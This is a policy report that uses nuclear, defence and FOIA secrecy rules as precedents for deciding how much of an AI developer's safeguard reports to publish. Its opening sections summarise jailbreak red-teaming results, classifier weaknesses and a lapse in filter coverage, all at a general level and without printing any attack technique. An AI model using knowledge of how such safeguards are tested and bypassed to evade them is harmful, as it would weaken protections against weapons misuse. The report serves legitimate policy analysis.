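# Nuclear, aviation and other rules for security-sensitive information as precedents for AI safeguard reports

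## What is in an AI safeguard report, and why would anyone keep part of it secret?

An AI safeguard report describes the safeguards a developer uses to keep people from misusing its AI model, how the developer tested them and why it thinks they are sufficient. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, checks on account holders and monitoring for abuse. Developers publish some of these reports, but they usually remove passages because a full description of a safeguard can help someone get around it.

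Other industries faced this problem long before AI developers did. Nuclear plants, airports, chemical factories and power companies have documents about their defences that an attacker would like to read. For decades, US law has let approved people see such documents while keeping them from everyone else, an arrangement that can be called a protected-disclosure regime. Whether any of these regimes would suit AI depends on what a safeguard report contains and who wants to read it.

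### The contents

A good example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its own policy calls for stricter protection once a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic begins by describing the threat, an attacker it expects to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The attacker would therefore need a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its restrictions) that works on most questions in the field and still yields accurate, detailed answers. Much of the later argument depends on this assumption, and Anthropic concedes that the protection would be weaker if a short conversation gave an attacker enough help.

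Anthropic uses several layers of protection. Classifiers, which are separate language models that read questions and answers, block dangerous material in real time. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks. Some customers with a legitimate need can use the model without the blocking once Anthropic has vetted them by hand. The company also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across the field, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. It has plans for adjusting the classifiers, often within one to ten days.

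The report then describes tests of the safeguards. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic also ran known jailbreak techniques against newer classifiers, using 25 harmful biology questions and about 10,000 test items. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent.

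The weaknesses Anthropic lists matter as much as the scores. The classifiers it deployed are smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic set them a lower target for wrongly blocking innocent requests, so they may be easier to beat. Later testing revealed several methods that extracted some dangerous information, usually in degraded form, and Anthropic wrote that it had found a remedy for each.

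The report ends by arguing that these safeguards are enough. Anthropic reads its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and it rejects a stricter reading that would cover every path. It expects a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. It also considers six other routes an attacker might take, including stealing the model itself, and judges them unlikely. Test results alone can't settle whether the safeguards are enough, because a reader could accept every number in the report and still think Anthropic's standard was too low.

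Anthropic now covers the same ground in periodic reports on catastrophic risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from February follows a similar order for each threat, describing the threat, then the protections, and then giving an overall judgement of risk. One entry in the table of contents is "[Appendix redacted]".

### Who wants which pages

A biologist who uses the model for ordinary work mostly wants to know how often the filters will refuse a harmless question. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained its classifiers against new jailbreaks, and wrongful blocking on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Safety researchers want the test design, since they can't judge a score without knowing what the testers tried. A rival developer would like to know how Anthropic built the classifiers and what they cost to run. A regulator has to decide whether the report's conclusion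 follows from the evidence. The pages on known weaknesses are the most useful for that purpose, and also the most useful to an attacker.

Government testing offers some evidence of how much detail helps people find flaws in safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic gave their testers its safeguard reports, the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its rules prohibit. The testers could then aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". They found a range of flaws, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its defences because patching that flaw alone would not have been enough. Anthropic is an interested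 party, and it offered no comparison with testers who lacked the documents. Still, it is plausible that the documents helped, and they could help attackers in the same way. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators with access to safety classifiers learn about bypass strategies that could aid adversaries if the information leaked.

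Not every detail carries this risk. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish the training that shapes a model's general behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. They argue that describing the training will generally reveal no specific vulnerability, whereas describing a classifier or a monitoring set-up could. They were writing about models that companies use internally, but the distinction also applies to public ones. It also suggests separating the details within a safeguard report by how much they would help an attacker. An attacker would learn a great deal from the exact list of what a classifier looks for, but little from the fact that four people in 339 beat it, except that doing so is hard.

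### Security, business and embarrassment

Developers also keep information secret for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic explained on the first page of its 2025 report that the internal version had more detail on proprietary company information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses still under revision. It gives similar reasons in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals from which it has removed intellectual property and details of current protections. The complete roadmap is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance.

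These reasons are respectable, but they justify different things. A security reason supports keeping a page from attackers while showing it to a regulator or a vetted reviewer, an outsider who has passed checks on identity, reliability or conflicts of interest. If the reason is commercial, it supports keeping the page from rivals and may have nothing to do with danger. When a document explains its gaps in a general note at the front, readers can't tell which reason applies to which gap. Anthropic wrote in an appendix that "details of our threat models are internal only" and gave no reason. For models that run on other companies' platforms, it cited "confidentiality reasons", which could mean security or commercial reasons.

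One reason for secrecy is embarrassment, though no developer gives it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that developers may hesitate to share stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards. A developer could describe that hesitation as a security concern, and an outsider who isn't allowed to read the withheld page would have no way to dispute this.

Developers do sometimes publish embarrassing facts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, ending in April. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the document, points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Attackers could no longer exploit the gap by the time Anthropic disclosed it. If it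 had still been open, disclosing it would have been dangerous as well as embarrassing, and Anthropic would have had a sound security reason to keep it secret until it was fixed.

There is a decent argument for letting companies share embarrassing findings privately with reviewers and regulators. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe that outside reviewers who promise confidentiality may get a more candid look at a company's practices. A company that must publish whatever it finds may also prefer not to look very hard. But this argument doesn't show that embarrassing findings would be dangerous to publish.

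### Public, controlled and classified

The US government sorts the information it holds into three broad levels. Public information is open to anyone. Classified information, the most restricted level, is open only to people with a security clearance who need it for their work. Officials classify most of it under an executive order, which requires them to find that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The Atomic Energy Act governs certain nuclear secrets separately.

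Controlled unclassified information falls between the two. It does not meet the test for classification, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still calls for agencies to protect it. The nuclear, transportation, chemical and power-grid regimes all belong to this middle level. This level is the natural place to look for an AI precedent because people can use the information in their jobs without a clearance.

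The middle level's weak point is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records and requires the agency to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. FOIA applies to a safeguard report only once a federal agency holds a copy. Marking that copy "controlled" does not create an exemption, so the agency must find one in the statute to withhold it. Four of the nine are the most likely to apply.

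Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. An agency can generally classify a document even after someone has requested it, but reviewers without clearances can then no longer read it.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, a guidance note for federal agencies, that statute must either forbid disclosure outright, set specific criteria for withholding, or name specific types of record to withhold. If Congress passed the statute after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also refer expressly to Exemption 3.

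Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government, and much of a safeguard report could qualify. The Justice Department suggested that agencies might use it for the plans of a nuclear power plant. Its note applied tests, based partly on competitive harm, that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This test fits safeguard reports awkwardly because it depends on how the company treats the information and hardly at all on what an attacker could do with it, so an embarrassing page might qualify as easily as a dangerous one.

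Exemption 5 protects memoranda within or between agencies that a party suing the agency could not obtain in court, such as drafts and advice that officials write before a decision. It might cover an official's memo on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but it would not ordinarily cover the developer's report.

### Why agencies went to Congress for secrecy statutes

For about thirty years agencies had an easier way to withhold sensitive records. Exemption 2 protects records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", which suggests routine matters such as parking and sick leave. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington stretched it to cover a manual on surveillance techniques, reasoning that Congress could not have wanted FOIA to help people evade the law. Lawyers came to call this broader reading "High 2", and agencies used it to withhold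 all sorts of sensitive material.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, had asked the Navy for data and maps about explosives at a base on Indian Island. The records gave the minimum safe distances between munitions stores and showed how far hypothetical blasts would travel. The Navy cited Exemption 2 and refused because the information, though of interest to neighbours, could also help a terrorist choose a target.

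By eight votes to one, the Court held that "personnel" means human resources and that blast maps have nothing to do with human resources. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy. It also noted how widely the stretched exemption had been used. Departments had cited Exemption 2 more than 72,000 times in 2009, and the Forest Service had wrongly used it on several occasions to withhold the location of birds' nests. The Court pointed to Exemptions 1, 3 and 7 (which covers law-enforcement records) as other ways to protect sensitive information, and left the Navy free to argue for Exemption 7 in the lower court. If those exemptions were not enough, the government could ask Congress for more protection. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the Court should not upset a workable reading that only legislation could now restore.

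The Justice Department then advised agencies that regularly handle highly sensitive records to consider seeking their own Exemption 3 statutes. Congress gave the Defense Department one on December 31, 2011, less than ten months after the ruling. The statute is section 130e of title 10, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of critical infrastructure security information*. The Defense Department later wrote, in *Exemption of Information on Military Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2018), that the section's purpose was to reinstate protection lost in *Milner*. The section's definition of critical infrastructure security information expressly includes explosives safety information, the kind of record Milner had requested.

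Congress attached a condition that the old reading of Exemption 2 had lacked. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary of Defense must determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the case for secrecy. Anyone can obtain the determination and its basis on request, so a requester who is denied the blast map can still find out why.

The department has continued to seek such statutes. The 2018 document was a request to extend section 130e to military tactics and rules of engagement. In 2026 the department proposed a further exemption, in *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, for controlled unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes. It argued that only some categories of controlled information have their own legal protection and that a uniform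 rule would be simpler. Transparency advocates replied that the change could significantly weaken public scrutiny of the largest federal agency, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). Anyone drafting a rule for AI safeguard reports would face the same choice between a general power and a narrow statute for a defined kind of record, which is easier to defend.

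### Two meanings of "safeguards"

One of the oldest of these statutory regimes protects Safeguards Information, a term that is easy to misread. In US nuclear law, it covers unclassified details of how plants and nuclear materials are protected against theft and sabotage. In international nuclear policy, "safeguards" usually means the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI safeguard is neither of these. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* uses "nuclear safeguards" for measures that include a classifier that looks for nuclear misuse in conversations with Claude. The shared word does not by itself make details of that classifier Safeguards Information.

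## How does the US protect nuclear Safeguards Information?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials in the United States, protects Safeguards Information (SGI) under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress added the section in June 1980, so the NRC already had its own secrecy statute when other agencies sought one after *Milner*. A FOIA exemption covers only an agency's own copy of a document, but section 147 also lets the NRC forbid a power company from disclosing a security plan that the company itself wrote.

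### The terms Congress set

Section 147, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of information that "specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed" protections. For special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), this covers security measures and the procedures for keeping track of the material. For source and byproduct material, such as natural uranium and the radioactive isotopes that hospitals and factories use, it covers only security measures. The section also covers security measures for equipment vital to a plant's safety, and the location of that equipment. The words "specifically" and "detailed" exclude general facts, such as the fact that nuclear plants have armed guards.

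The NRC must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national defence, by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. Unlike Exemption 4, this test depends on what an attacker could do with the information. A page that would only embarrass a plant or help its competitors does not qualify and, on a strict reading, neither does one that would help a saboteur only slightly.

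In practice the NRC applies the test to SGI as a whole rather than page by page. In *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the rule that set most of the current requirements, the NRC found that disclosing SGI in general would meet the test, and it listed the kinds of document that count as SGI. An employee marking a site's security plan only has to recognise it as one. This is practical, but a harmless page in a listed document can carry the marking without anyone having checked whether it would help a saboteur.

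Congress requires the NRC to "apply the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public or national defence. Whenever the NRC issues an SGI regulation or order, it must send Congress a report that names the type of information, justifies the finding of harm, sets out alternatives and explains why lighter restrictions would not be enough. Courts can review whether the section applies, using the FOIA procedure, in which a judge decides the question afresh and may read the record in private.

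Under the statute, the NRC can't use section 147 to keep information from the responsible committees of Congress. It also can't stop anyone from disclosing the routes and quantities of shipments of spent reactor fuel, high-level waste, source material or byproduct material.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) general rule, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (section 73.21 in the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires everyone who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information to protect it. Contractors have the same duty as the plant, and guards still have it after they leave the job. Police forces can use their own procedures, which are presumed adequate under the rule. Anyone who breaks the regulations faces civil fines, and the NRC notes that a wilful violation is a felony, which can mean prison. These penalties apply to any person, "whether or not a licensee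 of the Commission".

### Which documents, and which readers

Section 73.22 in the eCFR contains the detailed rules for power reactors, fuel plants, spent fuel stores and the most sensitive shipments. It starts by listing what to protect. For a fixed site, this includes the complete security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, duress codes and passwords, along with the number, weapons and arrival times of the armed responders. It also includes the adversary characteristics document, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

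Alarm layouts and site drawings count as Safeguards Information only if the public could not easily discern what they show. Engineering and safety analyses count only if they pass the statutory test of harm, which someone has to apply to each document.

The list also covers transport details, including shipment schedules, devices that immobilise a vehicle, arrangements with local police and safe places to stop along the route. It also includes inspection findings, and the parts of letters that repeat protected details. The NRC can add anything else within section 147 by regulation or order.

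The NRC can withhold some information that is not on the list. During the 2008 rulemaking, a commenter suggested that some licences should count as SGI because they show the types and quantities of radioactive material a company may hold. The NRC replied that these limits generally don't qualify, but that it could still withhold them if disclosure raised security concerns.

To read SGI, a person must first have a need to know. An older NRC definition, whose wording the agency revised in 2008, describes this as a decision by someone responsible for protecting the information. That person must find that the reader needs it for official, contractual or licensee duties. Expertise is not enough, and neither is living next door to the plant. (Parties to an NRC licensing hearing can ask for access under a special procedure.)

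The reader must then pass an FBI criminal history check based on fingerprints. The reader must also be judged trustworthy and reliable, usually after a background check. According to the eCFR, that check covers at least employment history, education, personal references and the FBI records. These checks are not a security clearance. The company must arrange the fingerprinting before it grants access, so much of the control over access rests with the organisation whose security the documents describe.

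Some people are exempt from the checks because of their jobs, including federal, state and local officials who plan security or respond to incidents, members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, and certain foreign representatives. They must still have a need to know the information. The NRC reasoned that fingerprinting them would disrupt inspections and slow communication in an emergency.

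### Marking, locking up and sending

Whoever prepares an SGI document must mark it at the top and bottom of every page. The first page must also give the name, title and organisation of the person who decided that the document contained SGI, the date of that decision and a warning about penalties. It need not give a reason or an expiry date. The rule requires writers to identify the protected passages only in the cover letters of correspondence with the NRC. Anyone who later wants to release the unprotected parts of a long report therefore has to work out which parts those are.

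An authorised person must keep control of the document while using it and otherwise lock it in a security container with nothing on the outside to show what it holds. Readers may make the copies they need without asking the originator, provided the copier doesn't keep an image that someone else could retrieve. To send a paper document, they must seal it in two envelopes, with the SGI marking on the inner one only, and may use ordinary first-class mail. To send it electronically, they need an NRC-approved secure device or approved encryption, except in an emergency.

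The computer rules are much stricter. Staff may work on SGI only on a stand-alone computer, one not connected to any network that unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer is kept in a locked container, it must start from a removable drive that holds the operating system and software, and staff must lock the drive away after use. A company can therefore mail its security plan but can't open it on a networked office computer. The NRC acknowledged in 2008 that people handle SGI more like classified information than like other sensitive unclassified material, such as business secrets.

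Section 73.23 sets lighter rules for a category called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling. It applies mainly to research and test reactors with less sensitive nuclear material, where the NRC expects disclosure to do less harm. The main differences, using FindLaw's copy of section 73.23, are these:

| | Section 73.22 | Section 73.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Locked security container | Locked drawer or cabinet |
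| Computers | Stand-alone machine | Machine assigned to the site, with a password or encryption on the files |
| Shipment schedules | Protection ends 10 days after the last shipment in a series | Release is possible 2 days after a shipment is complete |

Both sections set the same conditions for access: a need to know, an FBI check and a finding that the person is trustworthy. They also require the same page markings and double envelopes. A research reactor can use cheaper cabinets and ordinary computers, but it can't show its documents to a wider group of people. Section 73.23 also exempts typewriters from its computer rules, although typists must mark used ribbons and lock them up.

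### When protection ends

Most SGI has no end date. Section 73.22 requires holders to remove the protection once information no longer meets the criteria ("decontrol"). The NRC must make or approve that decision, or the person making it must consult whoever made the original determination. Whoever makes the decision must also check that the released material would not reveal SGI when combined with other information. But the section sets no date for a review and makes no one responsible for starting one.

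The rule also directs holders to destroy documents they no longer need, by burning them or shredding them into pieces no wider than a quarter inch. Other rules require plants to keep some security records for set periods. Once those periods end, a company could lawfully shred a document that had been harmless for years, even if nobody outside the company had ever read it.

Schedules for shipments of spent fuel, high-level waste, source material and byproduct material stop being Safeguards Information 10 days after the last shipment of a current series. If a plant sends out spent fuel once a month from January to June, the January schedule stays secret until 10 days after the June shipment, presumably because it could help an attacker predict the later trips. Once the last shipment has arrived, there is nothing left to intercept. This is the only protection in section 73.22 that lapses without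 anyone having to request or approve it. Congress kept the routes and quantities of these shipments out of the NRC's control, so the law protects little more than their timing.

The provision doesn't limit how long a series can last. If a plant shipped fuel every month for ten years and treated the shipments as one series, the first schedule could stay secret for the whole decade. The lighter rule in section 73.23 has a shorter wait. Holders "may" decontrol a schedule after two days, but this isn't automatic.

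The other provision covers inspections, where it is harder to tell when disclosure has become safe. Section 73.22 protects the parts of inspection reports, audits and investigations that contain details of a security system or disclose "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities". Once a plant has corrected a defect, disclosure is "subject to an assessment" that must consider factors such as "trending analyses" and the effect on other licensees with similar systems.

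The second factor matters because a description of how a sensor failed at one plant could guide an attack on other plants that use the same sensor. The same risk would arise from describing a jailbreak that one AI developer had blocked and another had not. The rule doesn't define "trending analyses", but the phrase probably refers to patterns across several findings. A series of repaired faults might show an attacker which part of a plant's security tends to break.

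A repair therefore removes the strongest reason for secrecy but does not trigger release. The rule sets no deadline for the assessment and doesn't specify what happens if nobody carries one out. A separate clause allows the release of investigation reports containing general information after corrective action, unless the NRC has another legal ground for withholding them. Automatic release would expose the other eleven plants before they could fix their sensors, so some caution is reasonable. But the NRC could have set a fixed period for repairs elsewhere, followed by release unless someone showed a continuing danger.

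### One report with two defects

To see how these rules work together, suppose NRC inspectors find two problems at a power plant in March. A camera doesn't cover one stretch of the fence, and an alarm doesn't sound when a particular cable fails. Staff move the camera within days, but the alarm needs a part that won't arrive until September.

Both findings describe the plant's security system, so the report contains SGI from the start. Its author works on a stand-alone computer and marks every page, and the first page names the official who designated the report as SGI. The cover letter can state that the enclosure is protected and that the letter becomes an ordinary document once separated from it. At the plant, the security manager can read the report because she has passed the checks and needs it to arrange the repairs. A press officer who has passed the same checks can't read it unless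 the job requires it.

In April a local resident requests the report under FOIA. The NRC can withhold the alarm finding under Exemption 3, relying on section 147, because someone could still exploit the defect. The NRC now needs to assess the camera finding. If other plants have the same blind spot, it has good reason to delay releasing the finding. If the camera was in the wrong place only at this plant, the NRC could release a short statement that a camera missed part of the fence and staff moved it in March. It would still remove anything that showed the current camera layout, because details of the security system stay protected whether or not they are defective.

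The part arrives in September and the plant repairs the alarm. That finding also becomes eligible for an assessment, but section 73.22 doesn't require the NRC to reopen the report or contact the resident, who may have to ask again. If the NRC refuses, the resident can go to court but would have to argue, without having read the finding, that publishing the account would no longer significantly increase the likelihood of sabotage.

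### How the rules grew, and what may change

The NRC used its 1980 power much more widely after September 2001. It issued orders to power reactors, fuel facilities and some holders of source and byproduct material. These orders protected new types of information and covered licensees that had never handled Safeguards Information before. A November 2003 order applied to companies that make or first distribute certain items containing radioactive material. Some of the orders created the modified-handling category.

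Congress originally required the NRC to report quarterly on how it was applying its SGI rules. That requirement ended in May 2000, sixteen months before the September 11 attacks, after which the NRC would have had much more to report. The NRC still had to justify each new regulation or order to Congress.

Before the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the NRC could require fingerprints only from those operating power reactors or applying to do so, according to NRC (2006), a revised proposal for the SGI rules. The Act extended the requirement to other businesses the agency regulates and to those that had given notice of plans to apply.

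The final rule of October 2008 took effect in February 2009 and turned much of what the orders required into general regulations. The NRC described its requirements as the minimum it found necessary. The revised proposal drew ten comment letters, six from industry and one from an individual, so that judgement received little scrutiny from outside the industry. One commenter complained that companies moving nuclear material would also have to follow the Transportation Department's secrecy rules for the same information. The NRC replied that a single security plan could satisfy both.

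The next large revision is under way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300) and, according to the NRC, to issue the final versions within 18 months. NRC (2026), the security proposal published in June 2026, argues that the agency's computer rules for SGI are too restrictive for unclassified information, particularly when the attackers that plants must prepare for don't include foreign states. It adds that stand-alone computers are a significant burden for companies designing security into new reactors.

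Under the proposal, approved readers could view SGI over a network while the files stayed on a server in a locked container. The system would have to prevent readers from saving copies on their own machines and meet the federal cybersecurity standard for controlled unclassified information. For voice calls, they could use commercial encryption that meets a federal standard without NRC approval. The NRC would also require "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance" that senders and recipients protect SGI, though it has regarded the two as equivalent since 2016. The proposed amendments to section 73.22 would not change the protected categories, the access checks or the corrected-defect rule.

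The SGI changes are a small part of a proposal that also covers guards, drills and drug testing. The NRC expects the full proposal to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement that the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists to save money.

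The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finished a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), which draws on the agency's schedule, gives January 12, 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule.

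Public regulations now require a nuclear power plant to have at least ten armed responders. The NRC proposes to drop that number and let each plant set its own minimum in its security plan. Security plans and the size of a response force are SGI, so the public would lose its only figure for the smallest force a plant may keep, even though this change would leave the SGI rules as they are.

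## How can the public judge nuclear security it may not read about?

People who live near a nuclear plant can't read its security plan. They can still ask to see Safeguards Information for a licensing hearing and read the few security findings the NRC publishes. Beyond that, they depend on Congress and its auditors, who can read the protected version.

### Asking for the documents in a hearing

When a company applies for a nuclear licence or asks to change one, people whom the decision may affect can request a hearing, usually before a panel of three judges within the NRC. They must submit "contentions", specific objections supported by facts or expert opinion. This is hard when the objection concerns a document they have never seen, so the NRC accompanies some licensing notices with an order that lets people request SGI while they prepare their case. Recent examples are NRC (2026), a notice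 about a change to the licence of the Perry plant in Ohio, and NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026), about a proposed uranium enrichment plant.

In a hearing, the organisation that produced a document normally decides whether a requester has a need to know. If the NRC's staff also hold the document, they decide instead. The requester must need the information for a specific contention and must have the training or knowledge to use it, so a residents' group will usually have to find an expert. If the group disputes the decision, the presiding officer (the judge or panel in charge of the case) decides whether it meets these conditions. Anyone who will read the document for the group must also pass the usual background checks, and a hearing officer from outside the case reviews any appeal by someone who fails.

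The public has to act quickly, but the government can take months to grant access. NRC (2025), a notice published that January, gave people ten days to request access and 60 days to request a hearing. The NRC's standard timetable for these requests has given its staff ten days to decide whether the requester has a need to know, and about six months from receiving the request to finish the background check and propose confidentiality terms, which the presiding officer must then approve. People who receive the documents generally have 25 days to file their contentions. The whole process can take more than seven months.

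A seven-month wait would be hard to fit into faster licensing, because it would take up more than half of a 12-month review. President Trump's 2025 order directs the NRC to complete licensing actions within 12 to 18 months or sooner, and in March 2026 the NRC proposed a shorter timetable for contested hearings.

### What opponents can demand in court

Courts have had to decide how far the NRC can rely on documents that its opponents aren't allowed to read. The longest dispute concerned Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied in December 2001 to store spent fuel there in up to 140 casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the NRC to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surroundings. The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider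 the environmental effects of their major decisions and to inform the public.

The NRC refused. It argued that an attack was too remote to count as an effect of the licence, that nobody could calculate the risk, and that NEPA didn't require a worst-case analysis. It also considered a public environmental review the wrong place to discuss sensitive security issues.

Judge Thomas (2006), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*. The NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of its defences against terrorism, so it could not reasonably dismiss terrorism as speculation. Thomas accepted that secrecy might change how the NRC conducted its environmental review, but held that it didn't excuse the NRC from conducting one. He added that the group could contribute its own evidence even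 if it couldn't read the NRC's.

NRC staff completed the study in 2007. They estimated that even in the most severe plausible attacks, the nearest resident would probably receive a dose well below 5 rem, the annual limit for US nuclear workers. They did not publish the details of those attacks. Mothers for Peace had proposed a scenario in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding and contaminates a wide area. The group inferred from the low published doses that the staff had left this scenario out.

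The group asked for a closed hearing in which it could read the underlying documents under a protective order. The NRC refused, arguing that even with such an order, the risks of sharing the material outweighed any benefit. It did agree to list the documents with the FOIA exemption it claimed for each, and it let the group dispute those claims.

Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. Neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires one, so the decision was up to the NRC. The court acknowledged that the group's lawyer and expert might have had the right clearances, but this didn't change the result. NRC staff had told the agency's commissioners that they knew of such fire scenarios and that these didn't alter the study's conclusion. The court accepted this as evidence that the NRC had considered the point. After more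 than eight years, the group had won the right to submit evidence but had no way to check what the NRC had done with it.

The 2011 ruling concerned an environmental review that used classified information as well as SGI, and it left the access procedure for other hearings in place. Still, it shows that an expert with a clearance may have no right to see the evidence. If a rule for AI safeguard reports let outsiders request access but gave them no right to it, even qualified experts could be refused.

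In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), Judges Hall and Thomas disagreed about how much a court should take on trust. The case was about the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. Public Citizen (an advocacy group), Mothers for Peace and the state of New York wanted the description to include air attacks. A related petition had asked for shields of steel beams and cables around important buildings.

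The court voted two to one to let the NRC leave air attacks out of the rule. Cynthia Hall wrote for the majority that private guards can't shoot down an airliner, and that the NRC could rely partly on the military and other agencies to prevent such an attack. The majority also let the NRC use secret information in writing the rule, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows the agency to keep SGI from the public. Sidney Thomas agreed on that point but dissented on the evidence about aircraft.

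The NRC had cited secret engineering studies that, by its account, confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas replied that the studies available in the record all contradicted this. One, from Argonne National Laboratory, warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The NRC had not mentioned these studies or explained why it disagreed with them. It had also not offered to let the judges read its own studies in private, even with passages removed, so Thomas wrote that they had to accept its description "on faith". This objection is strong because the NRC could have answered it without publishing anything secret. It could have shown its studies to the three judges, or at least said publicly that it knew of the contrary evidence and had reasons to reject it.

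### What the NRC took down and put back

Most people will never take part in a hearing, so they learn about a plant's security mainly from the NRC's website. The agency took the site offline in October 2001 and brought it back with less on it. In August 2004 it stopped publishing the security findings of its inspections, and that October it closed its online document library while staff searched it for sensitive material.

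The NRC also adopted a policy for documents that might help terrorists but don't count as SGI. NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* lists four factors that staff consider: the possible threat, the consequences of an attack, the connection to security programmes and whether the information is available elsewhere. The last factor is sensible, since withholding information that is already public does little to stop an attacker. But the policy applies to much more than the detailed security measures that Congress covered in section 147.

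The NRC later restored a small part of what it had removed. It now publishes the cover letters of security inspection reports but keeps the reports secret. A typical letter gives the number of findings and their general level of significance. It also states that the plant corrected each problem, or took temporary measures to compensate for it, before the inspectors left. A neighbour can learn that something was wrong, but not whether it was a broken camera or a guard who failed to search a visitor.

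The published grades are similarly vague. Inspectors rate findings at power plants as Green (very low significance), White, Yellow or Red (high significance). For security findings, the NRC tells the public only whether the grade was Green or "greater-than-Green", a label that covers everything from low-to-moderate to high significance. It withholds the details to avoid pointing attackers to a weakness, but that hardly explains why it can't publish the exact colour once the plant has fixed the fault.

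The NRC's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives national totals. In 2025 the agency carried out 162 security inspections at power plants and at the two factories that handle the most sensitive nuclear fuel. These produced 64 findings, 57 of them Green and none greater-than-Green. The other seven were violations graded on a separate scale, and two of those were serious enough for stronger enforcement. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

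The total number of findings fell by 48 percent from 2024. The number of inspections fell by only 10 percent, from 180, partly because a government shutdown paused them for six weeks. In June 2025 the NRC had also told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items in each area unless a plant was performing badly. The agency attributes the drop in findings partly to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and partly to its new approach to inspections. The public can't tell from these figures how much of the drop reflects better security rather than less checking.

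### Mock attacks

The most informative figures in the annual report come from force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks a plant and its guards try to stop it. The NRC has inspected each site this way every three years, normally with two exercises per inspection.

Inspectors first walk around the site and study where the guards take up position. They use a model of the plant to run through possible attacks and discuss what the police would do. They then design attacks aimed at likely weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

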